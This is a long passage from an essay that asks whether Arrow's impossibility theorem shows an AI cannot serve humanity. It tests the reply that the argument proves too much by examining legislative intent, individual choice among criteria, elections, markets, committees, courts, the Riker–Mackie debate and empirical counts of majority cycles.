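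A separate legal debate concerns legislative intent. Judges often try to work out what a legislature intended when it passed a law. In *A Positive Theory of Legislative Intent*, Schwartz, Spiller and Urbiztondo quote Easterbrook's view that legislatures, having many members, "do not have 'intents' or 'designs'". The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle defended a similar view in a 1992 article, *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"*, whose subtitle called legislative intent an oxymoron. This view is close to the claim that "humanity's values" refers to nothing.

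Many lawyers accept that Congress has no single intention on the hard questions that reach the courts. Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, finds this view among textualists, legal realists, pragmatists and followers of the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who agree on little else. They went on to argue about which way of reading statutes best respects the legislature's authority and the proper role of courts, rather than concluding that courts can't follow statutes. If a court can follow a law that has no single intention behind it, then perhaps an AI can serve people whose values form no single ordering. The comparison is imperfect, because a court has an agreed text to work from and no such text exists for AI.

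Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, agrees that Congress has no collective intention but rejects the usual explanation, that members' intentions are hard to combine. He thinks the reason is that Congress lacks the structure of delegation found in a corporation. Corporations also have many members who want different things, and if that were enough to rule out a collective intention, corporations couldn't have one either.

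Collazo's *Applying the Rule of Law Subjectively* shows what a relevant difference between institutions might look like. He argues that Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out legislative intent, because a legislature has no duty to satisfy IIA and its members may bargain according to how strongly they feel. Collazo thinks appellate judges must also bargain this way to produce majority opinions, but doing so conflicts with the claim that they apply the law objectively. Giving up IIA is therefore a bigger problem for a court than for a legislature. A defender of the impossibility argument could look for a similar difference between legislatures and AI, but would have to show that giving up IIA prevents an AI from serving people, not just that it makes the AI less objective.

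In 1990 Richard Pildes and Elizabeth Anderson responded more generally to legal uses of the theorem in *Slinging Arrows at Democracy*. They argued that people hold many values that don't reduce to a common measure, so a single consistent ordering is the wrong test of whether a democracy is rational. If they are right about values, one person can also lack a single consistent ordering.

### One person with several criteria

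The proof of Arrow's theorem doesn't depend on the voters being people. It needs several rankings of the same options and a rule for combining them, and one person's criteria can provide the rankings. Suppose someone is choosing among three apartments:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | A | B | C |
| Size | B | C | A |
| Commute | C | A | B |

If she prefers whichever of two apartments is better on most criteria, she prefers A to B for its rent and commute, B to C for its rent and size, and C to A for its size and commute. These preferences form a Condorcet cycle, even though they belong to one person rather than a group of voters.

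Arrow's conditions also apply to her choice. Weak Pareto requires her to prefer an apartment that is better on every criterion. A dictator would be a single criterion that always determines her choice, as when she takes the cheaper apartment no matter how small or distant it is. IIA means that her ranking of A and B depends only on how those two rank on each criterion.

In 1954 Kenneth May proposed a version of the theorem for individuals. According to *Pluralism, Intransitivity, Incoherence* (2009), he showed that, given certain further assumptions, someone who responds to several values will have intransitive preferences. Daniel Kahneman and others have since found that people's preferences are sometimes intransitive. In 1991 the philosopher Gregory Kavka asked more broadly whether individual choice is less problematic than collective choice. In a remark quoted in *Democracy Is More Important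 Than Avoiding Paradox*, a 2009 blog post, the economist Tyler Cowen similarly doubted that anyone could rule out every possible paradox, "not even when you're deciding which book to read next".

If this extension is right, the impossibility argument implies that nobody can serve a person who cares about several things. A rental agent who finds such a person a good apartment seems to be a counterexample. Anyone who accepts the argument's conclusion about democracy would then have to accept a similar one about agents, doctors and friends. Building a separate AI for each user wouldn't help, since each user would present the same problem. Korinek and Balwit acknowledge that a person's goals often conflict and may produce behavior that fits no utility function, but they treat this as a difficulty in working out what an AI's operator wants, not as proof that direct alignment is impossible.

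However, the philosopher Susan Hurley challenged May's argument, and criteria may not behave like voters. Voters can change their minds about the same candidates, so a voting rule has to handle many combinations of rankings. But the ranking of apartments by rent can change only if the rents do, and then the renter is choosing among different options. It is therefore less clear why she needs a rule that could handle any combination of rankings for these three apartments. One answer is that she will face other choices later and may want a consistent way to make them all.

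She can also weigh her criteria against each other. She might decide that saving $200 a month is worth an extra twenty minutes of travel each day, and such judgments could give her a consistent ranking. Arrow's objection to comparing utility between people is much weaker when one person is comparing things that matter to her. It would be somewhat stronger if, as Berlin thought, some values have no common measure.

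Easterbrook also thought individuals could be consistent. Each Justice, he wrote, "is dictator of his own decisions", so we can fairly criticize a Justice who contradicts himself even though we can't demand consistency from the Court. But Easterbrook treated each Justice as a single voter and assumed that each held an internally consistent position. He didn't address May's question of how someone with several conflicting values arrives at such a position.

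If people can weigh their own criteria but nobody can weigh one person's preferences against another's, the impossibility argument doesn't extend to individuals. It still extends to governments, which have to combine different people's preferences just as an AI serving humanity would.

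## Do democracies, markets and committees fall under the theorem?

The proves-too-much reply depends on the assumption that governments, markets and committees face Arrow's theorem in the way an AI would. The theorem covers any rule that takes people's rankings of a fixed set of options and returns a social ordering. Few institutions produce anything like a social ordering. An election normally produces a winner, a market an allocation of goods, and most committees a single decision. To test the reply, we have to check what each institution produces and which of Arrow's conditions it gives up.

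### Elections

Arrow thought his result covered every kind of election. He wrote that unless we know something in advance about people's preferences, no voting method removes the voting paradox, "neither plurality voting nor any scheme of proportional representation, no matter how complicated".

Mishra's running example shows how some common voting methods handle a majority cycle. Of every 100 voters, 30 rank A over B over C, 45 rank B over C over A, and 25 rank C over A over B.

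| Method | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality (most first places wins) | B 45, A 30, C 25 | B |
| Instant runoff (drop the option with fewest first places and transfer its votes) | C drops out, then A 55, B 45 | A |
| Borda (2 points for first place, 1 for second, 0 for last) | B 120, C 95, A 85 | B |

In the Borda count, A gets 60 points from the 30 voters who put it first and 25 from the voters who put it second, for a total of 85. B gets 90 + 30 = 120, and C gets 50 + 45 = 95.

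B wins the Borda count easily. But if C withdraws, A beats B by 55 to 45, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The breach of IIA can also be shown with C still on the ballot. If every voter moves C to last place, A scores 155 and B scores 145, so A overtakes B even though each voter still ranks the two as before.

Under instant runoff, preferences about C can also change whether A or B wins, because they can decide which two options reach the last round. Suppose three of the 30 voters who rank A, B, C move C from last place to first, making their ranking C, A, B. First places are now A 27, B 45 and C 28. A drops out, its 27 votes go to B, and B beats C by 72 to 28. The winner has changed from A to B, although no voter has changed their ranking of A against B and 55 percent still prefer A.

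Plurality and instant runoff only have to name a winner, so which condition they violate depends on how we turn their results into a ranking. If we rank the candidates by first-place votes, plurality always produces an ordering but violates IIA. We could instead hold a new plurality election for every possible set of candidates. Then A might beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, while B wins when all three stand. Each result depends only on how the voters rank the candidates who are standing, which is close to how Arrow first stated IIA. But no social ordering fits these results, because the two-candidate contests form a cycle. So under this interpretation, plurality satisfies IIA but doesn't always produce an ordering.

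Arrow's framework also fixes the options and the people, whereas a country uses the same voting method for decades with new candidates and voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the theorem is still relevant, because if no method meets the conditions for one set of candidates and voters, presumably none meets them as the candidates and voters change.

Breaking IIA may not be a serious fault in an election. The encyclopedia illustrates an objection of Mackie's with the American presidential election of 2000. IIA requires that the social ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush not depend on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln, which seems right. It also requires that the ranking not depend on what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot and a relevant alternative in any ordinary sense.

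However, giving up IIA has a practical drawback, because voters may be able to gain by misstating their preferences. Under Borda's method, a voter can help a favorite by insincerely putting its main rival last. When critics raised this problem, Borda reportedly answered that his scheme was intended for honest people. Ramon Lull and Nicholas of Cusa, who recommended similar methods centuries earlier, wanted voters to swear before voting that they would be honest.

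### Markets

Arrow applied the theorem to markets as well as voting, and concluded that "the market mechanism does not create a rational social choice". He called a choice rational if it follows a social ordering.

A market produces no such ranking. Suppose two households share 100 loaves of bread and 100 bottles of wine, and both like to have bread and wine in equal amounts. If each household starts with 50 of each, neither can gain from a trade that the other would accept, so no trade happens. The same is true if one household starts with 90 of each and the other with 10. Both allocations are market outcomes, and nothing in the trading process ranks one above the other.

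Arrow made a similar point about efficiency. Economists could argue that abolishing a tax on a commodity, together with a suitable redistribution of income, would make everyone better off. But many redistributions would do this, and society would need a way to choose among them before it could act.

The market also uses less information than a voting rule could. Arrow distinguished people's tastes, which concern their own consumption, from their values, which cover everything they care about in a society, such as a neighbor's well-kept lawn or more equal incomes. He thought that only tastes have a direct effect in a free market.

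Denis (2017), in *The Austrians and the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, quotes a footnote from the 1963 edition of Arrow's book in which Arrow argues that the market satisfies IIA and must therefore violate another condition. Arrow took that condition to be collective rationality, the requirement of a social ordering. He wrote that the violation is the familiar intersection of community indifference curves. Such a curve joins the total quantities of goods that could keep everyone at a given level of satisfaction. Curves that start from different distributions of income can cross, and then whether the community is better off with more bread or more wine depends on the distribution.

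Not everyone agrees that the theorem applies to markets. Boettke and Leeson, in *Hayek, Arrow, and the Problems of Democratic Decision-Making*, argue that market socialism, in which a state would plan the economy, depends on a stable social ordering or on democratic decisions, whereas a market can operate without any social ordering. They use the theorem against planning but not against markets, an approach that Denis traces to James Buchanan. Denis replies that the allocation that results from trading is itself a collective decision, even though nobody intended it, and that the proof does not distinguish between markets and other ways of choosing.

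Boettke and Leeson are right that people can trade without a social ordering, but a planning board can also adopt one plan without ranking all the others. Denis is right that a market determines who gets what. But Arrow's rule has to produce a ranking from people's preferences alone, while a market can't produce even one allocation unless it is already settled who owns what.

Denis also suggests that markets might escape the theorem, though he stresses that this is speculative. Arrow's rules use only rankings, while buyers in a market bid amounts of money. If one person offers £5 for an item and another offers £6, the item goes to the second, so markets may use the comparisons between people that Arrow excluded. But Denis acknowledges that the person who offers £5 may be poorer and may want the item more. In Arrow's account of competitive exchange, people's tastes and the distribution of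 income together determine the outcome. The bids therefore reflect rankings and budgets, and don't independently measure how much each person would benefit.

### Preferences over economic goods

One could also exempt markets from the theorem by rejecting unrestricted domain. Economists often assume that people care only about what they themselves receive and prefer more of it to less. This assumption excludes many of the rankings that Arrow's theorem allows, such as those of someone who wants to be poorer.

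If there were only one commodity, the assumption would be enough to avoid the impossibility. Each person could rank allocations in only one way, by the size of his or her own share, so a rule would have to handle only one profile. Arrow described an ordering that would work, which ranks allocations by total output and then ranks those with the same total in any order. This ordering has no dictator, because total output can rise while any given person's share falls.

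A second commodity brings the problem back. Arrow considered two people who divide ten units of each of two goods in one of these ways:

| Allocation | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of the first good, 1 of the second | 5 of the first good, 9 of the second |
| 2 | 4 and 2 | 6 and 8 |
| 3 | 3 and 3 | 7 and 7 |

Each time one person gains some of one good, he loses some of the other. So even though both people are selfish and want more, each could still rank the three allocations in any order. The theorem needs only three options that people can rank freely.

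Later work found that the impossibility persists under most restrictions of this kind. *Social welfare functions on restricted economic domains* (1991) considers continuous preferences on which more is always better. It shows that any set of profiles that permits an Arrow-style rule must be nowhere dense, which means roughly that every region of possible profiles contains a smaller region that the set misses entirely. There are exceptions, and Kalai and Ritz's *Characterization of the Private Alternatives Domains Admitting Arrow Social Welfare Functions* (1980) identifies exactly which families of preferences permit a non-dictatorial rule when everyone is selfish. It also shows that a family that permits such a rule for two people permits one for any larger number.

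Governments also decide on public goods, which everyone shares, such as street lighting. A review of *Arrovian theorems for economic domains* (1990) credits Ehud Kalai and Eitan Muller with showing in 1977 that Arrow's theorem holds for public goods too. A parliament that votes on a budget therefore can't avoid the theorem just because its options are economic.

The result changes if we ask only for a choice. Le Breton and Weymark (2000), in *Social Choice with Analytic Preferences*, studied a class of very smooth economic preferences. For these preferences, no rule that returns a social ordering can meet Arrow's conditions. But a rule that only picks acceptable options from whatever is available can meet strengthened versions of the corresponding conditions, provided that the available options fill a region with some volume. If we know preferences this smooth throughout any such region,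 we know them everywhere, so the independence condition rules out very little. This finding suits quantities that can vary continuously, such as amounts of bread and wine, but it doesn't help a town choose among three candidates for mayor.

### Committees

Committees and legislatures often decide among several proposals by voting on two at a time. Arrow observed that this is essentially the method that produces the voting paradox, and he saw the paradox "in a pure form" in then-recent debates in Congress about federal aid to state education. The options were no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial (church-run) schools.

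Arrow didn't report how the members ranked these options, but suppose their preferences formed a majority cycle: a majority prefers aid for both kinds of school over aid for public schools only, a majority prefers aid for public schools only over no aid, and a majority prefers no aid over aid for both. A bill to aid public schools comes to the floor, and someone proposes an amendment to include parochial schools. The amendment passes, but the amended bill then loses to no aid. Congress has chosen no aid, although a majority would have preferred the original bill.

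Each vote respects the majority and concerns only the two options before the members. But the procedure does not produce a social ordering, so the result depends on the sequence of votes. In any majority cycle of three options, the one that enters last wins, which gives an agenda setter some power over the outcome.

The economist Charles Plott showed that a group doesn't need a full ordering for its choice to be independent of the sequence in which it considers the options. Transitive strict preferences are enough, even if the group's ties aren't transitive. But relaxing the requirement only this far leads to Gibbard's oligarchies.

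A committee that works by unanimity is the most democratic version of this, because the oligarchy is the whole committee. It prefers one option to another only when every member does, and otherwise it treats them as tied. This rule satisfies weak Pareto and IIA and has no dictator. Like the 80 percent rule described earlier, it fails to return an ordering because its ties need not be transitive. The practical drawback is deadlock. In the running example, people disagree about the order of every pair of options, so whichever of the three is already in force stays in force.

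Other committees ask members to rank all the candidates and then add up points. Arrow criticized clubs that do this, using an example with three voters and four candidates, W, X, Y and Z. Two voters rank them X, Y, Z, W, and the third ranks them Z, W, X, Y. With 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for the four places, X wins with 10 points and Z gets 8. If Y leaves the race and the places are worth 3, 2 and 1, X and Z tie with 7 points each, even though all three voters ranked Y below X.

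Few committees would knowingly give up non-dictatorship, but even that condition can fail harmlessly. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a committee of three in which one member, Zelig, always adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest. Under majority voting Zelig is always on the winning side, because at least one other member agrees with him. He therefore counts as a dictator in Arrow's sense, though he has no opinions of his own. This can happen only because his habit restricts which preference profiles can arise, so it isn't an exception to the theorem. But it shows that an institution can break one of Arrow's conditions without being undemocratic.

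### Three judges and a contract

Courts usually answer questions instead of ranking options, as the Supreme Court did in *Tidewater*. Gärdenfors gives a simpler example in *A representation theorem for voting with logical consequences*. Three judges must decide whether a client is liable for breaking a contract. The client is liable if there was a valid contract and the client broke it.

| Judge | Was there a valid contract? | Did the client break it? | Is the client liable? |
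|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | No | No |
| Second | No | Yes | No |
| Third | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent. But the majority finds that there was a valid contract and that the client broke it, and then denies that the client is liable. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox.

The court could avoid the contradiction and still give the parties a verdict in either of two ways. It could vote only on the two underlying questions and draw the conclusion from the answers, but it would then hold the client liable although two of the three judges think the client is not. Or it could vote only on liability and find for the client, but it would then have no consistent majority view of the reasons.

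Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. According to Gärdenfors, their theorem relies on a strong condition called systematicity. If each judge gives the same answer to two questions, the court must also give the same answer to both, and this must hold for every pair of questions and every combination of views. Gärdenfors points out that their theorem and similar ones also require the group to accept or reject every proposition. He considers this unnatural because a group may have no view on some matters.

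Gärdenfors therefore dropped that requirement. Only an oligarchy satisfies the remaining conditions, which include a version of IIA. If the rule must also treat all voters equally, the group is guaranteed to accept a proposition only when every voter accepts it. The proof assumes infinitely many propositions, which Gärdenfors defends as a technical idealization.

In the contract case, a court that needed unanimity would reach no finding on any of the three questions. Unlike a discussion group, a court can't leave the matter undecided. If it doesn't find the client liable, the client presumably owes nothing, so the court has in effect decided for the client.

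### How exact is the parallel?

The table below shows what each institution produces and what it gives up. Where an institution doesn't produce a ranking, the last column describes what happens when we try to construct one from its decisions.

| Institution | What it produces | Condition given up |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality election or instant runoff | A winner | IIA if we rank candidates by the count; a social ordering if we compare winners across different sets of candidates |
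| Borda count | A ranking by points | IIA |
| Market | One allocation, which depends on who owned what at the start | A social ordering, according to Arrow |
| Committee that votes on amendments | One option, which may depend on the sequence of votes | A social ordering |
| Committee that requires unanimity | A change that everyone wants, or the status quo | A social ordering, because ties need not be transitive |
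| Court that votes on each question | A set of answers | None of Arrow's conditions directly; the answers may contradict each other |

The reply is right that Arrow's theorem constrains these institutions. No election law or committee procedure could turn every possible profile of preferences into a social ordering while meeting Arrow's other conditions. The effects can be serious, as when a bill fails even though a majority would have preferred it to the status quo. Sen's theorem also constrains states that protect individual rights.

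Most democracies and markets never attempt to solve the problem that the AI faces in the impossibility argument, so it would be misleading to say that they solve it tolerably well. A parliament can pass a budget, and a market can distribute bread, without anyone ranking all the possible budgets or distributions. The reply therefore challenges premise 1, which holds that serving people requires a social ordering, more directly than it challenges premise 2, which concerns where the ordering must come from.

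The Borda count is the exception because it ranks every option, and it is also the closest parallel to RLHF. It adds up points from each voter's ranking and violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), but clubs have long used it to elect their officers.

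## Does the survival of democracy show that it is coherent?

The proves-too-much reply relies on the claim that democracies work tolerably well, and "work" can mean three things. A democracy may endure, continuing to hold elections and change governments without collapsing. It may serve people's interests, for instance by keeping them safe and fed. Or its decisions may express one will, so that an election result or a law is what the people as a whole want.

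A system can do one of these without the others. A monarchy can last for centuries while doing little for its subjects. An appointed water board can keep a city healthy without expressing anyone's will. So we need to know in which sense democracy works before we use it as a counterexample to the impossibility argument.

### Riker's attack on the will of the people

William Riker defended elections in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) but denied that they express a single will. The Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless* gives his definition of populism as the view that the will of the people ought to be government policy and that people are free when their wishes are law.

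Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, distinguishes a strong and a weak version of the populism that Riker attacked. On the strong version, an election result is the one correct representation of the voters' preferences. Riker objected that sensible voting rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. In the running example, plurality and Borda's method choose B, while instant runoff chooses A. Riker took Arrow's theorem to show that no rule is good enough for its result to count as the correct one.

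On the weak version, a result is an acceptable representation of what people want, given the rule they have adopted. Riker objected that results can be manipulated. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that if a voting rule allows three or more outcomes and must handle every possible profile, then either one person's favorite always wins or some voter can sometimes gain by lying. In the running example, B wins under plurality. But the 25 percent who rank C, A, B prefer A to B, and if they pretend that A is their favorite, A wins with 55 percent. Anyone who looked only at the ballots would conclude that most people like A best. An agenda setter can also change a result.

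Riker therefore called election results arbitrary. Dowding explains that Riker meant they need not reflect what voters really prefer, not that they are random or unpredictable. Mackie accuses Riker of fallaciously inferring that we can never trust a result from the fact that any one result might be manipulated. Dowding agrees that Riker sometimes seems to reason this way, but thinks Riker's main claim holds without that inference.

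Riker wanted elections to provide a way to remove rulers. A politician who expects to lose office for corruption or incompetence has a reason to avoid both, whether or not the voters share any common view. One objection is that arbitrary results would give politicians no such reason. Dowding answers that bad politicians only have to be somewhat more likely to lose than good ones. This seems right, but it requires election results to carry some information about what voters think.

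Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn raised a more serious objection, that Riker gave no theoretical reason to expect less arbitrary results from the liberal institutions he favored than from populist ones (Patty and Penn, *The Debates Surrounding Social Choice*, 2014). But Riker didn't rely on voting alone. He named constitutional limits as the main defense against "populist excesses" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2013).

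### What a Rikerian can say about AI

A follower of Riker can accept the whole comparison between democracy and AI. Neither a parliament nor an AI can carry out the will of a large group, because there is usually no such will. "Serving humanity", understood as doing what humanity wants, would then be a bad goal for an AI for the same reason that "the will of the people" is a bad description of what a parliament does. The Rikerian can also compare the two by asking whether the people affected can remove whoever or whatever governs them.

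But Riker's defense of elections is enough to support the proves-too-much reply. He thought rulers would oppress people less and waste less if voters could remove them. If he was right, democracy serves people's interests without a social ordering.

The reply requires only that democracy serve people's interests. Survival alone does not show this, because a government that robs its people may also survive. A democracy that serves people's interests without expressing a single will is a counterexample to the general claim behind premise 1, that nothing can serve a group unless a social ordering represents the group's values.

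Calling one government better for its people than another ranks two options for a group, so one could object that talk of people's interests brings back the social ordering. But a few such rankings make only a partial ordering, like the one Korinek and Balwit propose. We can judge that a people is better off with clean water than with cholera and still have no view on how its museums should divide their grants. Someone who denies even the judgment about water needs a stronger argument than Arrow's theorem, which doesn't rule out rankings that everyone shares.

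So a Rikerian can reject "serving humanity" as a goal if it means expressing humanity's will, but Riker's argument gives no reason to reject it if it means serving people's interests.

### Mackie and the Powell amendment

The reply has a stronger counterexample if Riker was wrong about the will of the people, because democracies would then do what he thought impossible. In *Democracy Defended*, Mackie argued that Riker was wrong. Patty and Penn note that more than half of the book's nearly 500 pages concern majority cycles, and that Mackie tried to refute every claim that one had occurred in real politics.

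Riker's first major example was a 1956 bill in the US House of Representatives to fund school construction. The Powell amendment would have limited the money to states with integrated schools. Futility Closet's *Addition and Subtraction* (2013) describes how Riker divided the House into three groups. Republicans opposed federal aid but supported integration, northern Democrats wanted the amended bill but would accept the original, and southern Democrats wanted the money without the condition.

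| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | No bill | Amended bill | Original bill |
| Northern Democrats | Amended bill | Original bill | No bill |
| Southern Democrats | Original bill | No bill | Amended bill |

If any two groups together form a majority, these rankings produce the same kind of cycle as the one imagined earlier for aid to parochial schools. The House adopted the amendment and then rejected the bill. According to Riker, the amendment killed a bill that most members wanted.

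The weak point in Riker's account is the claim that most members preferred the original bill to no bill. The House voted on whether to amend the bill and then on whether to pass the amended version, so neither vote tested that preference. If a majority would have rejected the original too, there was no cycle. Having no bill would have beaten both versions, and the House would have reached the correct result under majority rule. Riker's account also doesn't explain why northern Democrats voted for the amendment. If they could foresee that the amended bill would fail, they should have voted against the amendment and settled for the original.

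In *Assuming irrational actors* (2009), Mackie challenges Riker's interpretation and points out that Riker told the story in two versions, while Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers gave a third in 1990. The disagreement shows how much a supposed cycle can depend on guesses about preferences that the votes didn't record. In *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory* (2009), Mackie says more generally that nobody has demonstrated a cycle in an actual legislature. Cycles may still have happened, since legislatures rarely vote on every comparison needed to find one.

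### How often do majorities cycle?

Ranked ballots are better evidence because they show how each voter compares all the candidates that voter ranked. Researchers can compare these ballots with what chance alone would produce.

Suppose each voter is equally likely to hold any of the six strict rankings of three options. Three voters then have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible profiles. A cycle occurs only if one voter ranks the options ABC, another BCA and the third CAB, or if the three voters hold the reverse of these rankings. The voters can hold each set of three rankings in six ways, so 12 of the 216 profiles, or 5.6 percent, have a cycle.

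For a very large electorate, the chance of a cycle is about 8.8 percent. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other in a one-to-one majority vote. A voter has a 2/3 chance of ranking A first or last, which moves A's margins against B and C in the same direction, and a 1/3 chance of ranking it second, which moves them in opposite directions. The two margins therefore have a correlation of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. In a large electorate they are approximately normal, so the chance that both are positive, making A the Condorcet winner, is 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π), or about 30.4 percent. B and C each have the same chance, and only one of the three can win, so there is a Condorcet winner about 91.2 percent of the time and a cycle otherwise.

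Mackie considers it unrealistic to assume that all rankings are equally likely, because people live in the same world and have similar needs. He also writes that the slightest departure from this assumption makes cycles less likely as the number of voters grows. This is true if people lean towards one option, but not for every departure. If voters drew their rankings at random in the proportions of the running example, a larger electorate would make a cycle more likely. How often cycles occur therefore depends on voters' actual preferences.

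The best recent counts come from Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, who tested a new voting method on several large collections of ballots.

| Collection | Number | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| US ranked-choice elections, including 28 for officers of the American Psychological Association | 538 | 2 |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 14 |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 0 |
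| Online polls | 22,309 | About 26% |

In the first three collections together, 16 of 1,936 elections (about 0.8 percent) had no Condorcet winner. The share would be far higher if all rankings were equally likely. These elections also usually had more than three candidates, which should make cycles more common.

The online polls with a Condorcet winner had 9 options and 33 ballots on average, compared with about 5 candidates and 71,000 voters in the American elections. Some of the polls without a Condorcet winner may have had ties, which are common in small groups and can leave no Condorcet winner even without a cycle. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates ties from cycles in a mixed collection that also includes sports results and rankings of cities. There, 86 percent of cases had an option that beat all others, and a further 8 percent had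 one that lost to none but tied with some. Among the city rankings, only 37 percent had an outright winner. Political elections rarely lack a Condorcet winner, but this may not hold for other kinds of choice, such as an AI's choice among thousands of possible outputs.

The counts also don't show how often majority preferences form a social ordering. An election can have a Condorcet winner and still have a cycle among the other candidates. Such a cycle matters little to a town that needs one mayor, but premise 1 of the impossibility argument requires a complete ranking.

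Both American exceptions were close. In the 2022 race for a school board seat in Oakland, California, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. In a 2021 Minneapolis city council race with about 10,000 voters, one of the three margins was 15 votes. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) suggests that the Minneapolis cycle might have disappeared if voters had been able to rank all five candidates.

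Mackie thinks a rule such as Borda's method or plurality can settle a cycle. Patty and Penn object that these rules may disagree, so whoever picks the rule may also be picking the winner. Todd and Volić's results partly support each side. Three established methods for resolving cycles agreed on the winner in 14 of the 16 elections, and ties complicated the other two, but Todd and Volić's own method agreed with them in only six.

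Riker's first argument doesn't require a cycle. In the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, Andy Montroll was the Condorcet winner, but Bob Kiss won under instant runoff, which the city used, and Kurt Wright would have won under plurality. The same ballots could therefore have elected three different mayors, depending on the voting rule. Such cases are also rare. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) finds that instant runoff almost always elects the Condorcet winner. Mackie is therefore largely right about who wins elections, though Riker is right that nothing guarantees it.

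### How badly do voting rules fail?

Arrow's conditions are all or nothing, so a rule that violates IIA in one odd case fails it as completely as one that violates it in every election. In *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025) replace this pass-or-fail test with two scores between 0 and 1, which they calculate for a given rule and set of ballots.

The first score measures stability. To calculate it, one removes each candidate in turn, applies the rule again, and counts the swaps of neighboring candidates needed to turn the old ranking of the remaining candidates into the new one. With five candidates, each removal leaves four, and completely reversing a ranking of four takes six swaps, so the maximum total is 5 × 6 = 30. The score is 1 minus the total number of swaps divided by this maximum, so a rule that always scores 1 satisfies IIA.

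The second score measures respect for majorities. It depends on the pair of candidates for which the fewest voters agree with the rule's ranking. If at least half the voters agree with the rule on that pair, the score is 1. If a smaller share α agrees, the score is α/(1 − α), which falls to 0 when the rule goes against a unanimous preference.

Sana and colleagues illustrate the scores with a five-candidate council election in Renfrewshire, Scotland, in 2022. The swap counts below follow from their scores.

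| Rule | Swaps out of 30 | Stability | Respect for majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 2 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| One point for each of a voter's top two | 2 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| One point for each of a voter's top three | 3 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Plurality | 6 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Single transferable vote | 8 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

A score of 0.44 means that about 31 percent of voters agreed with the rule's ranking of some pair of candidates, while about 69 percent disagreed. Yet all five rules put the same candidate first, and she was also the Condorcet winner. The rules differed only in how they ranked the other candidates.

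Across more than 1,000 Scottish elections, Borda's method most often had the highest score on both measures. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single transferable vote, a relative of instant runoff that Scotland uses to fill several seats at once, because it wasn't designed to produce a ranking. Sana and colleagues also doubt that higher scores always make a rule fairer, since a very stable rule may respond too little when preferences change. Still, they present their scores as an answer to Mishra, who showed what voting rules can't do perfectly. Borda's method violates IIA, but in this ward it did so by only 2 swaps out of a possible 30. So the rule that standard RLHF resembles is among those that violate IIA least on real ballots, at least with a handful of candidates.

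### Why legislatures are stable

In theory, cycles are much easier to produce in legislatures than in elections, because a legislature can combine many issues into one bill, while elections usually offer only a few candidates. When policies differ in two or more ways, such as spending on schools and roads, usually no package beats all others, and an agenda setter may be able to lead members to almost any result through a series of majority votes.

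Real legislatures don't behave like this. In 1981 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so much stability, and answered that members trade votes. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast replied the same year that legislative rules explain it. In a 1979 paper that Dowding treats as the origin of this idea, Shepsle had already argued that institutions bring order to what would otherwise be chaos.

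One such rule divides the issues. Suppose that one committee handles schools and another handles roads, and that no amendment may link the two. If a member's preferred spending on roads doesn't depend on spending on schools, each vote is only about how much to spend on one issue. Preferences about each amount are then likely to be single-peaked, so the median member's choice wins on both schools and roads. A majority might still prefer some other combination, but nobody is allowed to propose it.

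Other rules limit who may make proposals. Suppose A is current policy in the running example and only one committee can propose a change, which the other members must accept or reject without amendment. If the committee proposes C, it passes by 70 to 30. B would beat C by 75 to 25, but the committee can keep C in force by never proposing B. The policy is then stable even though majority preferences still form a cycle. Riker had already objected in 1980 that people also choose the rules, so those who lose under one set of rules may try to change them.

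Mackie argues instead that legislatures are stable because majority rule itself tends to keep results near the center. He cites work by William Bianco and colleagues on the "uncovered set", usually a small region near the middle of the members' preferred positions. In a reanalysis of laboratory voting experiments, 93 percent of the results fell within it. On this account, majority preferences may still cycle, but mostly among moderate options that differ little.

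The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in 1983 that cycles help democracies survive. If no majority is permanent, people who lose today may win on the same issue later, which gives them a reason to accept defeat peacefully. Mackie replies that this requires extreme minorities to have a real chance of winning. These minorities have little chance if results stay near the center, and if results stray far from it, he thinks the arbitrary and extreme decisions would anger people more than the hope of winning would console them.

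Democracies might therefore survive because majority preferences are mostly coherent, because rules stop members from acting on the incoherent ones, or even because cycles give losers hope of winning later. We can't tell from survival alone which explanation is correct, so we can't conclude from it that democracy expresses one will.

### If cycles never occurred

Mackie's defense depends on how often cycles occur. In *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory*, Ingham (2018) argues that their frequency doesn't matter for his objection to the principle that an election result is legitimate only if the people consider it no worse than any other feasible result. The principle is a claim about what legitimacy is, so it should give sensible answers in imaginary cases as well as real ones.

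Ingham imagines an election with informed voters, honest candidates and no unfair inequality. B wins by Borda's method, but majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If "the people prefer" means that a majority prefers, then the people prefer another candidate no matter who wins. The principle implies that this election can't have a legitimate result, even though everyone has behaved perfectly. Ingham finds this implausible and concludes that the principle is wrong.

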